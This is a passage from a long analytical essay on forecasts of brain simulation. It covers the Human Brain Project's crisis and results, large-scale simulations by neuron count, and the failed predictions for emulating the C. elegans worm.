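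The project's board agreed to mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich research centre in Germany. His 27-member committee reported in March 2015. According to AMICOR's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (2015), a repost of an article by the journalist Stefan Theil, all but two members agreed with the critics almost point by point. They asked the project to set fewer objectives, make them concrete and achievable in the time available, bring back cognitive neuroscience, and describe its mission faithfully to the public.

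The Commission's reviewers reported in the same month. Grant, in *Human Brain Project Reviewed*, summed up their message as reform or die. Six months later, the project's managers called what appears to be the same review positive in slides for their funders, published as FLAG-ERA's *Human Brain Project Board Of funders* (2015). Each description may fit parts of the review, but a funder who saw only the slides would have had little reason to worry.

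The board had already voted, on 26 February 2015, to disband the three-man executive committee, which ended Markram's control of the project. Destexhe dates the project's effective separation from Blue Brain to these reforms. Katrin Amunts, a brain-mapping specialist at Jülich, became scientific director in 2016. Under her leadership the project gave up on simulating the human brain at the level of cells and focused on brain imaging, coarser models and shared software.

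### What the money bought

The project received €607 million of the promised €1 billion, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023), a reprint of a *Nature* article. The Commission's expert panel later described the full €607 million as EU funding, but the project's brochure says the figure includes partner contributions, which is consistent with an EU share of €406 million.

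If the EU and the partners were each supposed to contribute €500 million, the partners accounted for roughly three quarters of the shortfall. The EU paid about 81 per cent of its share and the partners about 40 per cent of theirs. Research Professional News reported in 2015 that the mediators had found national agencies reluctant to take part. The threatened boycott may have made this worse, but no one has shown by how much.

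Amunts and her colleagues produced a detailed atlas of the human brain. They cut donated brains into sections 20 micrometres thick, stained the cells and combined digital images into three-dimensional maps. Because brains differ, the maps show how likely each point is to belong to a given region. There are now more than 200 maps, and the work revealed six previously unknown regions in the prefrontal cortex. Such an atlas shows where types of tissue lie, but it isn't a connectome.

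The atlas is available on EBRAINS, an online platform that also holds data, models and simulation software, and gives researchers access to supercomputers. EBRAINS had about 160 tools and 8,475 users by September 2023, according to the Commission's expert panel report, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024).

The best-known medical result is a way of planning epilepsy surgery. When drugs don't work, surgeons can help patients by removing the tissue where their seizures begin, if they can find it. Viktor Jirsa and colleagues scan the patient's brain, work out how its regions are connected, and give each region equations for the average activity of its neurons. They fit the model to recordings from the patient and use it to estimate where the seizures start. They can also simulate an operation before a surgeon performs it. In 2019 they began a trial,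 EPINOV, which recruited 356 people in France. The team had not reported results when the panel completed its assessment in July 2024.

These models cover a whole human brain, and some models of this type run on a laptop. They contain no individual neurons, so they are brain simulations but nowhere near emulations. Jirsa's software grew out of a project that began in 2008, five years before the Human Brain Project. The Human Brain Project's two brain-inspired computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, also came from earlier research programmes, but its funding helped turn both into services that outside researchers could use.

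Opinions of the Human Brain Project differ. Pipa and colleagues credit it with a "transformative impact" on several fields, although they found some of the research fragmented and wrote that nobody yet fully understands the human brain. Frégnac told *Nature*, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theorist who left after signing the open letter, expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and saw none. John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, thought the shift to EBRAINS had produced a valuable tool. These views are compatible because the defenders are mostly judging the project's tools and the critics mostly what it taught us about the brain.

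The result also depends heavily on which promise we score.

| Promise | Date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital version of one cell "or even the whole brain" (2012 summary box) | 2020 | One cell long before; no whole brain built from cells |
| First simulations of the human brain (2012 article) | End of the 2010s | Coarse models of regions only |
| Complete human brain (2012 chart) | 2023 | Missed and still open |
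| First versions of six computing platforms (2013 grant) | 2016 | Delivered in 2016 |
| Emulation of the brain's computational capabilities (2013 grant) | "Ultimately" | Still open, with no date to miss |

The platforms are easy to overlook because nobody argued about them. Engineers had built similar software before, and the team delivered the platforms on time during a leadership crisis.

### Who gained from an early date

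The timing suggests that Markram did not promise a brain within ten years because a ten-year grant was on offer. He made the promise in his TED talk in July 2009, a year before the Commission invited proposals, and while he was competing for the grant he moved the date later, from 2019 to 2023. The new date matches the end of a ten-year grant awarded in 2013, and he may have chosen it for that reason. But he also tied it to the arrival of exaflop computers, and no public document establishes why he chose it.

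The contest gave a confident forecast a much better chance of winning. This could happen even if every applicant were honest. Suppose six equally capable teams each estimate how much they can achieve in ten years, with random errors that average out to zero. If judges pick the two highest estimates, they will tend to pick teams that have overestimated. With normally distributed errors, the two winners will be too optimistic by about 0.95 standard deviations on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. Real judges also weigh other things, so the effect in the flagship contest was probably weaker, but it would have worked in the same direction.

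Some scientists have also said directly that ambition helped the project win. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist outside the project, doubts that it would have won "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". Destexhe, who defends the project, is sure that it could not have existed without Markram, who presented it masterfully to the EU's reviewers. In *Say What Was Not Said*, Jirsa (2021) argues that a large project needs a vision big enough to convince funders and interest other scientists. So a critic and a defender of the project largely agree that ambition helps to win funding. But none of the three sat on the selection panel, so their accounts cannot show how much the ten-year date mattered to the judges.

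The other participants gained too. Frégnac and Laurent admit that neuroscientists, "ourselves included", joined without accepting "certain promises used to sell" the project. These neuroscientists thought such an opportunity was unlikely to come again and trusted that the details would be worked out later. In 2023 Frégnac wrote that most participants had been convinced from the start that a fully digitized human brain was unlikely within ten years. He added that most of them probably didn't think they had to deliver what the project had promised.

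If Frégnac is right, the people who were going to do the work never believed the public forecast, and an anonymous poll of the consortium in 2012 would have produced a much later date than the chart in *Scientific American*. But Frégnac did not survey them, and he was writing after the project had failed to produce the brain, when it was easy to remember having doubted it.

### Who could have objected

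Participants knew the most about the plan and had the most to lose by attacking it. Those who objected early, such as the theorists in 2011, left, and the bid went ahead without them. Outsiders could speak freely, but their criticism was easier to dismiss because they were competing for European research money and many feared that the project would take funds from basic neuroscience. Destexhe still attributes much of the criticism to ego and personal conflicts with Markram, although he offers no evidence for this and the mediators largely agreed with the critics.

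Doubts about simulating a human brain were common by 2012, when Markram answered some of them in his article, but no one organized a mass protest over the predicted date. The open letter came two years later, after the directors had cut a whole field out of the project. Perhaps a share of the money had kept some doubters quiet, or perhaps they had sincerely hoped to steer the project from inside and gave up when the directors overruled them.

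The Commission was in the best position to object, since it could have made payments depend on progress towards a simulated brain. It reviewed the project regularly, but the project's leaders revised many objectives along the way and the Commission often changed its reviewers between phases. Frégnac complains that as a result nobody tracked the work by one standard from start to finish. In his 2021 essay, he suggests that the Commission was lenient because funders who have spent enough can no longer turn back, and the project becomes "doomed to succeed". He says that some of the Commission's own officers shared this view, though his report is second-hand.

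### What the missed date cost

Judging by the record, missing the 2023 date on his chart had very little consequence for Markram. He had lost control of the project eight years earlier, in 2015, because of how he and his fellow directors had run it. By 2023 other people were in charge and had long since adopted different goals, and Markram did not attend the closing events.

The project's leaders presented their new aims as the sensible ones. In a closing paper that Frégnac quotes, they wrote that a full replica of the brain was "neither achievable nor does it seem of clear practical use". Pipa and colleagues treated building a research infrastructure as the project's specific objective. They reported that the project had exceeded 9 of its 15 performance indicators, particularly those for institutions using or contributing to EBRAINS. In EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, Amunts welcomed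 the verdict as outside recognition that the project had achieved its vision. In March 2023, the Commission turned down a request for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, but it granted that amount in January 2024.

This was a reasonable way to judge ten years of work by hundreds of people, most of whom had never promised to simulate a brain. But it also meant no one had to account for the forecast that had helped win the money. That forecast probably did more harm to other scientists than to the people who made it. Jorge Mejias, who joined the project in 2019, told *Nature* that scepticism about it continued long after the crisis. Frégnac worried that neuroscience would face a funding winter like those that followed inflated claims about AI.

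Pressure from the contest can't explain the miss by itself, because the graphene project won the same prize under the same rules. According to Frégnac's summary of its final report, the graphene team delivered 60 to 70 per cent of the specific applications it had promised. Even allowing for self-reporting, that is far better than anything Markram could report about the human brain. Frégnac explains that the graphene team was doing engineering, organised as an industrial project, while the brain project depended on concepts that nobody had. The contest's incentives help to explain how an overconfident forecast got funded, but not why the brain was so hard to simulate.

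### Do the shortfall and the change of plan excuse the forecast?

Markram did set a condition in 2012. He wrote that the goal would be achievable "only if we obtain the support we need", and the project received about 61 per cent of what it expected. A forecast that depends on funding lapses if the money doesn't come. Let $M$ be the milestone and $F$ full funding. The forecaster is estimating $P(M \mid F)$, while most readers want to know $P(M)$:

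$$P(M) = P(M \mid F)\,P(F) + P(M \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)$$

For example, if the milestone has a 50 per cent chance with full funding and none without it, and full funding has a 40 per cent chance, then the milestone's overall chance is only 20 per cent. On this view, Markram could have been right about the chance of success with full funding while his readers were badly misled about the chance of getting that funding.

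Even full funding would not have paid for a detailed simulation of the human brain. Destexhe estimates that this work was perhaps 10 per cent of the project by budget and effort. He offers the estimate as a defence, arguing that it is unfair to judge everyone by Markram's goal. But 10 per cent of €1 billion is €100 million, and Markram had said in 2010 that the computers alone might cost a billion dollars. Other parts of the project, such as supercomputing, would have helped, but hardly enough to close the gap. The budget never matched the public promise, and anyone who had read both in 2012 could have noticed.

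The change of plan is a better excuse for the missed deadline. From about 2015 the Human Brain Project was no longer trying to simulate a human brain cell by cell, so its failure to do so by 2023 is weak evidence of what eight more years of effort would have achieved. Blue Brain kept trying on a smaller budget, and ended without completing a simulation of even a rat brain.

The mediators asked for objectives that the project could achieve in the time it had, and its next leaders dropped the goal of a full replica partly because they concluded it was not achievable. They had other motives, including peace with their colleagues, but their conclusion still counts as evidence against the forecast. The forecast would be easier to excuse if a government had cancelled the project to pay for a war. But Markram was predicting what a consortium of more than a hundred universities would do over ten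 years, so he also needed to estimate the chance that his own partners would refuse to follow him.

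## Simulations measured by neuron count

Neuron count is the easiest property of a brain model to measure. While Blue Brain was adding detail to a small piece of cortex, other groups used much simpler cells and built models as large as their computers allowed. Some of these models have at least as many neurons as a human brain.

### IBM's cat-scale simulation

In November 2009, an IBM group led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation larger than a cat's cerebral cortex. *Archives for 2009* (Modha, 2009) reports that it had about 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses. The simulation ran on a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. The work was part of SyNAPSE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to develop brain-inspired electronics. IBM wanted the simulation partly to guide the design of a chip.

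The model used point neurons, and its synapses changed strength with use. Much of the wiring followed statistics from a detailed study of circuits in the cat's cortex. When the researchers gave the network a stimulus, activity spread through it in a pattern they found remarkably similar to those seen in experiments on real brains. One second of brain activity took between 100 and 1,000 seconds to compute, though Modha also mentions a run that took 83. IBM's announcement, which appears in R&D World's *Moving Closer to a Cognitive Computing Chip*, called the simulation "near-real-time".

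Modha wrote that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat" and that neuroscientists did not yet know how to wire up a thinking system. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he told every journalist who interviewed him that the model was a cat-scale simulation and not a cat brain. Some journalists ignored the distinction. Discover's *IBM’s billion neuron simulation can match a cat’s brainpower* credited the simulation with more brainpower than a cat, and the full headline of Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011) ended with "and All of the Cat Brain".

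Markram protested in an open letter to IBM's chief technology officer, with copies to reporters. He called the announcement a scam. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM’s Cat Brain Simulation as “Shameful and Unethical”* (2009) quotes him calling it a "mass deception of the public". His main scientific objection, quoted in Futurismic's *IBM cat-brain sim actually a scam?* (2009), was that point neurons have no branches or detailed ion channels and so leave out "99.999% of the brain". Markram was not a neutral judge, because Modha's project competed with his own.

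Seung thought the letter cast doubt on Markram's work too. In the book excerpt in Scientific American, he wrote that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain, and he asked how outsiders could know that Markram wasn't a scammer as well. Modha judged the model by its size, while Markram judged it by its cellular detail. IBM had built a model of the size it claimed, but by Markram's standard it had barely started. The paper won a Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards achievements in high-performance computing, so the judges did not have to decide whether the model resembled a cat's brain.

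Modha's group also predicted when a simulation on the scale of the human cortex would be possible. It extended the trend in supercomputer speeds by ten years, much as the hardware forecasts in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap did. The group estimated that a human-scale model would need 4 petabytes of memory, and more than an exaflop to run in real time. It wrote that a near real-time simulation "may become possible" in 2019 with such a machine. Markram had named the same year in his TED talk, but Modha forecast only a model's size and speed.

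### More neurons than a human brain

IBM reached human size seven years before that date. In October 2012 it ran a network of 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses on Sequoia, then the world's second-fastest supercomputer. The run was 1,542 times slower than real time, so one second of activity took about 26 minutes. The title of the announcement, *1014* (Modha, 2012), stands for $10^{14}$, the number of synapses DARPA wanted its future hardware to reach. Modha thought the agency had probably taken this target from published estimates for the human brain.

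The network had 77 regions. The connections between regions were based on a map of long-distance pathways in the macaque brain, and software assigned the connections within each region at random. The neurons were mathematical abstractions that the group had designed for a chip. Modha added a clarification to the announcement: "We have not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain."

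The 2012 model had six times as many neurons as a human brain, but they averaged only about 260 synapses each, compared with 5,000 to 10,000 in the cat-scale model. IBM's first simulation in the series, in December 2006, had 8 million neurons and 50 billion synapses. By 2012 the number of neurons had grown about 66,000-fold, the number of synapses about 2,700-fold, and the computer's memory 1,500-fold. Synapses take up most of the memory in such a model, so their number could not grow much faster than the memory did. The number of neurons grew much faster because the group gave each one fewer synapses.

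This milestone was almost purely scaling-bound. IBM had already done the same thing on a smaller scale and needed no discovery about brains to go larger, so anyone who knew when the next supercomputers would arrive could have forecast the simulation's size fairly well.

### Brain scans and detailed cells

Later groups used more biological data. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the Digital Brain, a model from Fudan University in Shanghai with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. The team started with scans of the paper's corresponding author and divided his brain into about 24,000 small blocks. They gave each block point neurons in proportion to its volume of grey matter. They then used diffusion imaging, which tracks water moving along nerve fibres, to estimate how likely any two blocks were to be connected. Software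 generated individual synapses at random according to those probabilities.

Diffusion imaging doesn't show which way signals travel along a fibre. Lu and colleagues also gave cortical neurons an average of 1,000 inputs, although real ones can have 10,000. Even so, the model used 14,012 GPUs and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often its neurons fired.

The team compared the model with functional MRI scans, which measure changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The average correlation between the real and simulated signals was 0.93 for a brain at rest. But software had adjusted the model's synapses to match the same recording, so the correlation mainly shows that the adjustment worked.

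In a second, harder experiment, one of the authors lay in the scanner and rated how pleasant 30 pictures were. The team fitted only the model's main visual area to the new scans and left the rest at its resting settings. The average correlation across the brain fell to 0.53, with 0.79 in the cerebellum and 0.35 in the brainstem. Regions with more connections to the visual area matched better, which is some evidence that the large-scale wiring was useful. The model's activity also predicted the ratings moderately well, with a correlation of 0.575.

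We can learn little from these results about the value of simulating 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. Lu and colleagues matched the scans with a network of 200 million neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the full number, and reported that a larger network drawn from the same structure gives very similar signals. Each block in the full model contains 3.6 million neurons on average, and the scan yields one signal for all of them. This test could not show that the remaining 85.8 billion neurons made the model more like a human brain.

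In 2025 a Japanese and American team used far fewer neurons but modelled each in much more detail, simulating a whole mouse cortex with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire (2025) that each neuron had hundreds of compartments. Neulite's *Publication*, a page by the developers of the simulation software, specifies a "perisomatic" model, in which the active ion channels sit around the cell body and the branches conduct passively. If each neuron had 300 compartments, the computer had to update 2.7 billion voltages, so the neuron count badly understates the computation.

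The Allen Institute supplied data on cells and on the pathways between regions, but the pathway data do not identify individual synapses. The simulation ran up to 32 times slower than real time and had no plasticity, neuromodulators or detailed sensory input. It covered only the cortex, whereas Markram had planned a complete rodent brain for 2014. Arkhipov told GeekWire that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". He presented the simulation as a test of technical feasibility and said that a macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could also fit on Fugaku.

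The largest of the recent models is CerebroSim, which Feng, Lyu and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University in China described in September 2026. They simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. They built the model much like the Digital Brain, with point neurons and wiring probabilities from scans. The synapses could not learn, because the researchers thought there was too little evidence to set the rules of plasticity for a whole brain.

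They plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons in a normal and an epileptic version to illustrate the model's behaviour. They judged that the epileptic version looked suitably unstable, but did not compare either version with recordings from people. They also reported how efficiently the program used the computer, but not how fast it ran relative to a brain.

The program sustained 24 petaflops, about 1 per cent of those nodes' theoretical peak. Feng and colleagues explain that delivering spikes involves little arithmetic and many scattered memory reads. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise judge that memory and the links between processors now limit mammal-sized simulations more than raw computing speed. The low utilisation also counts against forecasts such as Modha's, which used operations per second to estimate when a human-scale model would run in real time. LineShine exceeds both of his hardware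 requirements, but the fastest published speed among these human-scale runs is the Digital Brain's 65 seconds for each second of activity.

| Run | Source of the wiring | Neurons | Computing time per second of activity | Tested against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM cat-scale, 2009 | Statistics from cat cortex | Point neurons | 83 to 1,000 seconds | General activity patterns in real brains |
| IBM on Sequoia, 2012 | Macaque map between regions, chance within them | Abstract units for a chip | 1,542 seconds | Computing performance |
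| Digital Brain, 2022 | One person's scans, with random synapses | Point neurons | 65 to 119 seconds | The same person's brain scans, using a smaller network |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | Atlas of pathways between regions | Hundreds of compartments each | Up to 32 seconds | Computing performance |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | Brain scans, with random synapses | Point neurons | Not reported | Computing performance and plausible spike patterns |

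Some researchers think size matters in itself. Markus Diesmann's group in Jülich, Germany, plans to run a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about as many as the human cortex has, on the JUPITER supercomputer. In Futurism's *Computer Brain*, Diesmann argues that large networks "can do qualitatively different things than small ones". That may be true, but testing it would require a large simulation that looks for something a smaller network cannot do, and none of the five runs in the table included such a test.

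### Synapses from a formula

None of the five models used a map of individual synapses. This allowed CerebroSim to run a network without storing any synapses.

A simulator normally stores a list of each neuron's targets, with a strength and a delay for each connection, and looks up that list when the neuron fires. Feng and colleagues replaced the list with a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that produces a random-looking sequence from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence.

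A toy network of 16 neurons, numbered 0 to 15, shows how this works. Let the seed for neuron 7 be $r_0 = 7$, and let the formula be

$$r_{k+1} = (5r_k + 3) \bmod 16$$

where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. The formula gives 6, 1, 8 and 11, so neuron 7 sends its spike to those four neurons. The program can then forget them. When neuron 7 fires again, the same seed produces the same four targets. CerebroSim's generator is more elaborate and also produces the strengths and delays, using a stored statistical description of which groups of neurons connect.

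Feng and colleagues measured the memory savings on 144 nodes, in a test covering about 0.78 per cent of the brain's regions. Regeneration and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8 per cent of the original. This required extra computation, but they found that it had a negligible effect on the running time.

The method works because the synapses came from a formula, not from measurements of a brain, so the same formula can regenerate them. No known formula produces the wiring of a particular person's brain, so a program would have to store it. Identifying one target among 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so a plain list of 100 trillion targets would fill about 460 terabytes, even without strengths and delays. Synapses that learn would also need storage, because their strengths depend on what has happened to them.

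Changing CerebroSim's seed would produce a different set of 100 trillion synapses that fits the scans just as well. Researchers studying the average behaviour of large networks can handle this by running several seeds and seeing which results stay the same. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy a particular person's brain, because what that person has learned presumably depends on details that would change with the seed.

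*Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a technical description of the Fudan platform, explains that the program generates tables of connections and then loads them onto the GPUs. These connections are also random draws, so storing them in memory does not make them any more realistic.

### Has a human brain been simulated?

If a forecasting website had asked in 2004 when a computer would first simulate a human brain, the answer would have depended on the resolution criterion.

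The loosest criterion is a running model with at least 86 billion neurons, wired in any way and at any speed. Eugene Izhikevich, a researcher at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, met it on 27 October 2005, before the Human Brain Project or IBM's series had begun. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* quotes his own account of a model with 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion synapses. A cluster of 27 processors took 50 days to simulate one second. Storing a quadrillion synapses would take a petabyte even at one byte each, so he presumably regenerated them as the program ran. According to acamedia.info's *Large brain simulations*, the run was a benchmark to show what resources a human-sized model would need.

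In a lecture reported in TCU 360's *Researcher imitates real brain activity*, Izhikevich then forecast that a model of this size might run in real time by 2016 on just under a million processors. The figure fits a simple calculation. Fifty days is 4.3 million seconds, so running in real time would have required about 117 million of his 2005 processors. If processors doubled in speed every 18 months, they would be about 128 times faster by 2016, and 0.9 million would be enough. Sequoia had almost 1.6 million processor cores by 2012, but it ran far slower than real time even with IBM's simpler neurons.

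A stricter criterion also requires that the number of neurons in each area and the connections between areas come from scans of a human brain. Lu and colleagues met it in 2022, or in 2024 if we use the date of journal publication.

The strictest criterion is the "minimal brain emulation" of Zanichelli and colleagues, which requires an accurate map of the synapses. No such map of a human brain exists, so nobody has met the criterion.

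| Criterion | First met |
|---|---|
| At least 86 billion neurons, with any wiring | 2005 |
| The same size, with areas and pathways from human scans | 2022 |
| Minimal brain emulation | Not met by December 2026 |

A forecast of 2019 would have been 14 years too late by the first criterion and three years too early by the second. The third has not yet been met. Markram's forecast for 2019 is less ambiguous because he promised a detailed, realistic model, which rules out Izhikevich's. Modha's forecast was clear about size but left "near real-time" undefined.

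New projects can give "brain simulation" further meanings. In November 2026, researchers at Stanford University announced a plan for a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), they intend to train a model on data they will collect over five years. Such a model could count as a brain simulation if it reproduced the brain's responses, even if it contained no model neurons. A neuron count would then be useless for judging it. A fair criterion would have to specify how accurately the model must predict recordings not in its training data.

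## The worm whose wiring has been known since 1986

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so computing power has never been the obstacle to simulating its brain. A team in Cambridge published a nearly complete map of its wiring in 1986, so scanning wasn't the obstacle either. Anyone who thought a brain simulation mainly needed a connectome and a fast enough computer should have expected a working simulation of the worm by the 1990s. In 2011, two people predicted when one would be finished, and both were wrong.

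### What the 1986 map leaves out

John White and his colleagues made the map by hand from electron microscope images of sliced worms. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the team first tried a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, found it inadequate, and traced the neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. The project took about 15 years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the map cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 prices, or about $5 million in total.

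The 1986 wiring diagram contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly from one cell to another. White's team assembled it from five worms, including a larva and a male, so it describes a typical worm rather than any individual. Other teams have since mapped about ten more worms. Even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses.

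The map shows which neurons are connected, but not whether one excites or inhibits the other, or how strongly. Guessing is impractical, because even if only the signs of 20 connections were unknown, there would be more than a million possible combinations. A later team estimated each synapse's strength from the number of slices it spans, but a synapse's size doesn't show whether it is excitatory or inhibitory.

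Each neuron also responds to its inputs in its own way, depending on its ion channels. Researchers have electrical recordings for only a small subset of the worm's channels, and modellers fill the gaps with values from other species. Most of the worm's neurons don't seem to spike, so modellers can't simply use the standard point neuron with a firing threshold.

The map also omits neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons release and that can affect cells not connected to those neurons by a synapse. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them. OpenWorm (2026), a roadmap from a volunteer project to simulate the worm, lists 31,479 peptide-receptor interactions to add to its model, about six times the number of chemical synapses in White's map.

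In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and recorded the responses of the others, covering 23,433 pairs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also influence one another outside synapses.

### The forecasts of 2011

In October 2011 the blogger Jeff Kaufman looked for a successful simulation of the worm, as a guide to how soon anyone might copy a human brain. He had expected to find one, but the closest was a virtual worm from Hiroshima University that backed away when poked on the head. The Hiroshima team did not know how strong the connections between neurons were, so it used software to search for values that produced the right movement. Kaufman called this "kind of cheating". He concluded that whole brain emulation was probably hundreds of years away.

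Two people with newer projects replied. One was David Dalrymple, an MIT researcher, who thought the connectome was "not actually very helpful" for emulating the worm. He compared it to a circuit diagram that shows the wires but not the component symbols. His project, Nemaload, would use optogenetics, a technique for controlling genetically modified neurons with light. An automated system would stimulate individual neurons in a living worm, record how the rest of the network responded, and use a statistical model to choose the next neuron to stimulate. After thousands of rounds, the data would show how each neuron affected the others.

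Dalrymple expected to finish in two to three years and said he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. He admitted he was prone to "putting ridiculously near-future dates on major breakthroughs". When another reader asked for probabilities, he gave a 76 per cent chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by 8 June 2014, and 99.8 per cent by 1 January 2020. *Whole Brain Emulation* (niconiconi, 2021), a review of the worm projects, reproduces both figures.

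These numbers allowed very little room for delay. Dalrymple gave a 24 per cent chance of missing the 2014 date and a 0.2 per cent chance of missing both. If the first date passed without success, his chance of success by 2020 should therefore have been

$$1 - \frac{0.002}{0.24} \approx 99.2\%$$

So he thought his schedule might slip, but was almost certain that five and a half more years would be enough. If a forecaster is well calibrated, only about one in 500 predictions made with 99.8 per cent confidence should be wrong. Other readers told him at the time that he was too confident. He agreed that his estimate probably reflected the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, but he didn't change the estimate. He also declined to define "complete" or "functional", because he would know success when the result satisfied him.

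The other reply came from Stephen Larson, a founder of OpenWorm. The project grew out of a tweet on 1 January 2010 in which the software engineer Giovanni Idili made a new year's resolution to "simulate the whole C. elegans brain". By late 2011 the group had published a structural model of all 302 neurons and planned to connect it to a simulated body.

OpenWorm's early aims had no deadline. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) aimed to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. *The OpenWorm Project* (2015) set the long-term goal of reproducing the behaviour of a normal worm in a variety of environments. The closest thing to a date came from Smithsonian Magazine, which expected the separate models of the brain and body to be unified "months or years from now". In 2015 Larson told CNN that OpenWorm was only 20 to 30 per cent of the way to where it needed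 to be. The project did unite the brain and body models, and published the result in 2018.

Larson's plan was controversial from the start. Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who works on brain scanning, told Kaufman that one of the scientists behind the original connectome data advised against simulating the worm until there were better measurements of its neurons. Larson replied that a simulation could use placeholders for the missing values, such as the signs of synapses, and would show experimenters which ones to measure. This is a good reason to build an incomplete model, but it doesn't help predict when anyone will fill in the gaps.

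After hearing from both projects, Kaufman made his own forecast in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011). He thought that with the people then working on the problem, we would "probably have a nematode simulation in about ten years". Extrapolating roughly to humans, he reasoned that the worm would have taken 25 years of work in total, and that a person might need 100 times as much discovery, or 2,500 years. Early success might attract ten times as many researchers and reduce this to 250 years. He stressed the uncertainty, but did not expect anyone to upload a person (copy their mind into a computer) this century.

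| Forecast or aim | Date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple expects to finish the worm | 2013 to 2014 | Project abandoned by late 2013 |
| Dalrymple gives a complete functional simulation 76% | June 2014 | Missed and still open |
| Dalrymple gives the same simulation 99.8% | January 2020 | Missed and still open |
| Kaufman thinks a simulation is probable | About 2021 | Missed by his own later standard |
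| OpenWorm aims to reproduce a normal worm's behaviour | None | Basic crawling |

### Kaufman's test

Kaufman's forecast had no resolution criterion either. His complaint about the Hiroshima model implied that the connection strengths had to come from real worms, but he didn't say how anyone would check. He supplied a test three years later, after a science website reported that researchers had uploaded a worm into a robot. The robot's software used the worm's connectome, but its builder seemed to have set every connection to +1 or −1. In *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014), Kaufman objected that real worms can learn, for instance to seek out a temperature they associate with food. They do this without growing new neurons or connections, so he reasoned that they must be changing the strengths of existing ones. Every worm simulation at the time kept those strengths fixed.

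He proposed an experiment that would count as good progress towards a real upload:

1. Train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way, and another group to respond in the opposite way.
2. Scan worms from both groups.
3. Build a computer model from each scan and run it.
4. Present the stimulus to the models and check that each responds as its original did.
5. Show that the models can learn similar things in their simulated environment.

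This is a good resolution criterion because both groups have almost the same wiring. A model of a typical worm would respond identically whichever group it was supposed to represent, and adjusting it until it crawled well would not help. To pass, the scan has to capture what an individual worm has learned. If researchers tossed a coin to decide how to train each of ten worms, a method that captured nothing about their training would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten.

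The test also doesn't require agreement on which biological details an emulation needs. A model that omits neuropeptides will fail if they are essential to the memory, and otherwise the omission won't matter.

The team taking the test should fix its method of turning scans into models before it learns which worm belongs to which group. If it knew each worm's training, it could search the scans for any chemical trace of that training and program the matching response by hand. Passing the test would show only that one simple memory had survived, which is much less than a worm's full behaviour.

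There is some reason to think a scan could find such a memory. One reader pointed to a study by Alcor, a cryonics organisation, in which worms trained to react to a smell still did so after being frozen and revived. The memory apparently survived as physical structure, without continuous brain activity.

### The review after ten years

In the 2021 review, subtitled "No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years", niconiconi found that neither OpenWorm nor Nemaload had produced a simulation that behaved like a real worm. Dalrymple had left Nemaload in 2012, although OpenWorm's history of the field dates the project's end to October 2013.

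The title was a little too harsh. One commenter described a model from Johns Hopkins University that set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and reversed when it bumped into a wall. Dalrymple cited serious progress in recording the worm's whole nervous system. But he knew of no published work that combined such recordings with controlled stimulation of individual cells, which he still thought necessary.

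He also explained that he had been wrong because he was overconfident about how easy Nemaload would be with the microscopes and machine learning of 2012, and even more overconfident that other people would continue the work. From 2014 to 2017, he wrote, hardly anyone did. He guessed that undergraduates in one MIT laboratory, who occasionally looked into the problem for a month during a summer internship, accounted for 3 to 8 per cent of the global effort.

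Kaufman acknowledged that his forecast had failed. He described it as a prediction that someone would teach a worm something, upload it and verify the learned behaviour by about 2021, and said the field was "nowhere near on track". This was stricter than his 2011 wording, which mentioned only a simulation, although forecasters more often loosen a criterion after a miss.

Kaufman did not offer a new date for the worm. Another commenter asked what he would think if someone convincingly emulated worms in 2042. He said he would still expect a human emulation to be at least 58 years away, and that more than forty years of work on a worm would make him expect a longer wait for humans. His critic answered that we can learn little from slow progress by a few small teams, just as a poorly funded laboratory's failure to land a rocket upright in 1980 would not have shown that doing so would take centuries.

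### BAAIWorm and the current state of the field

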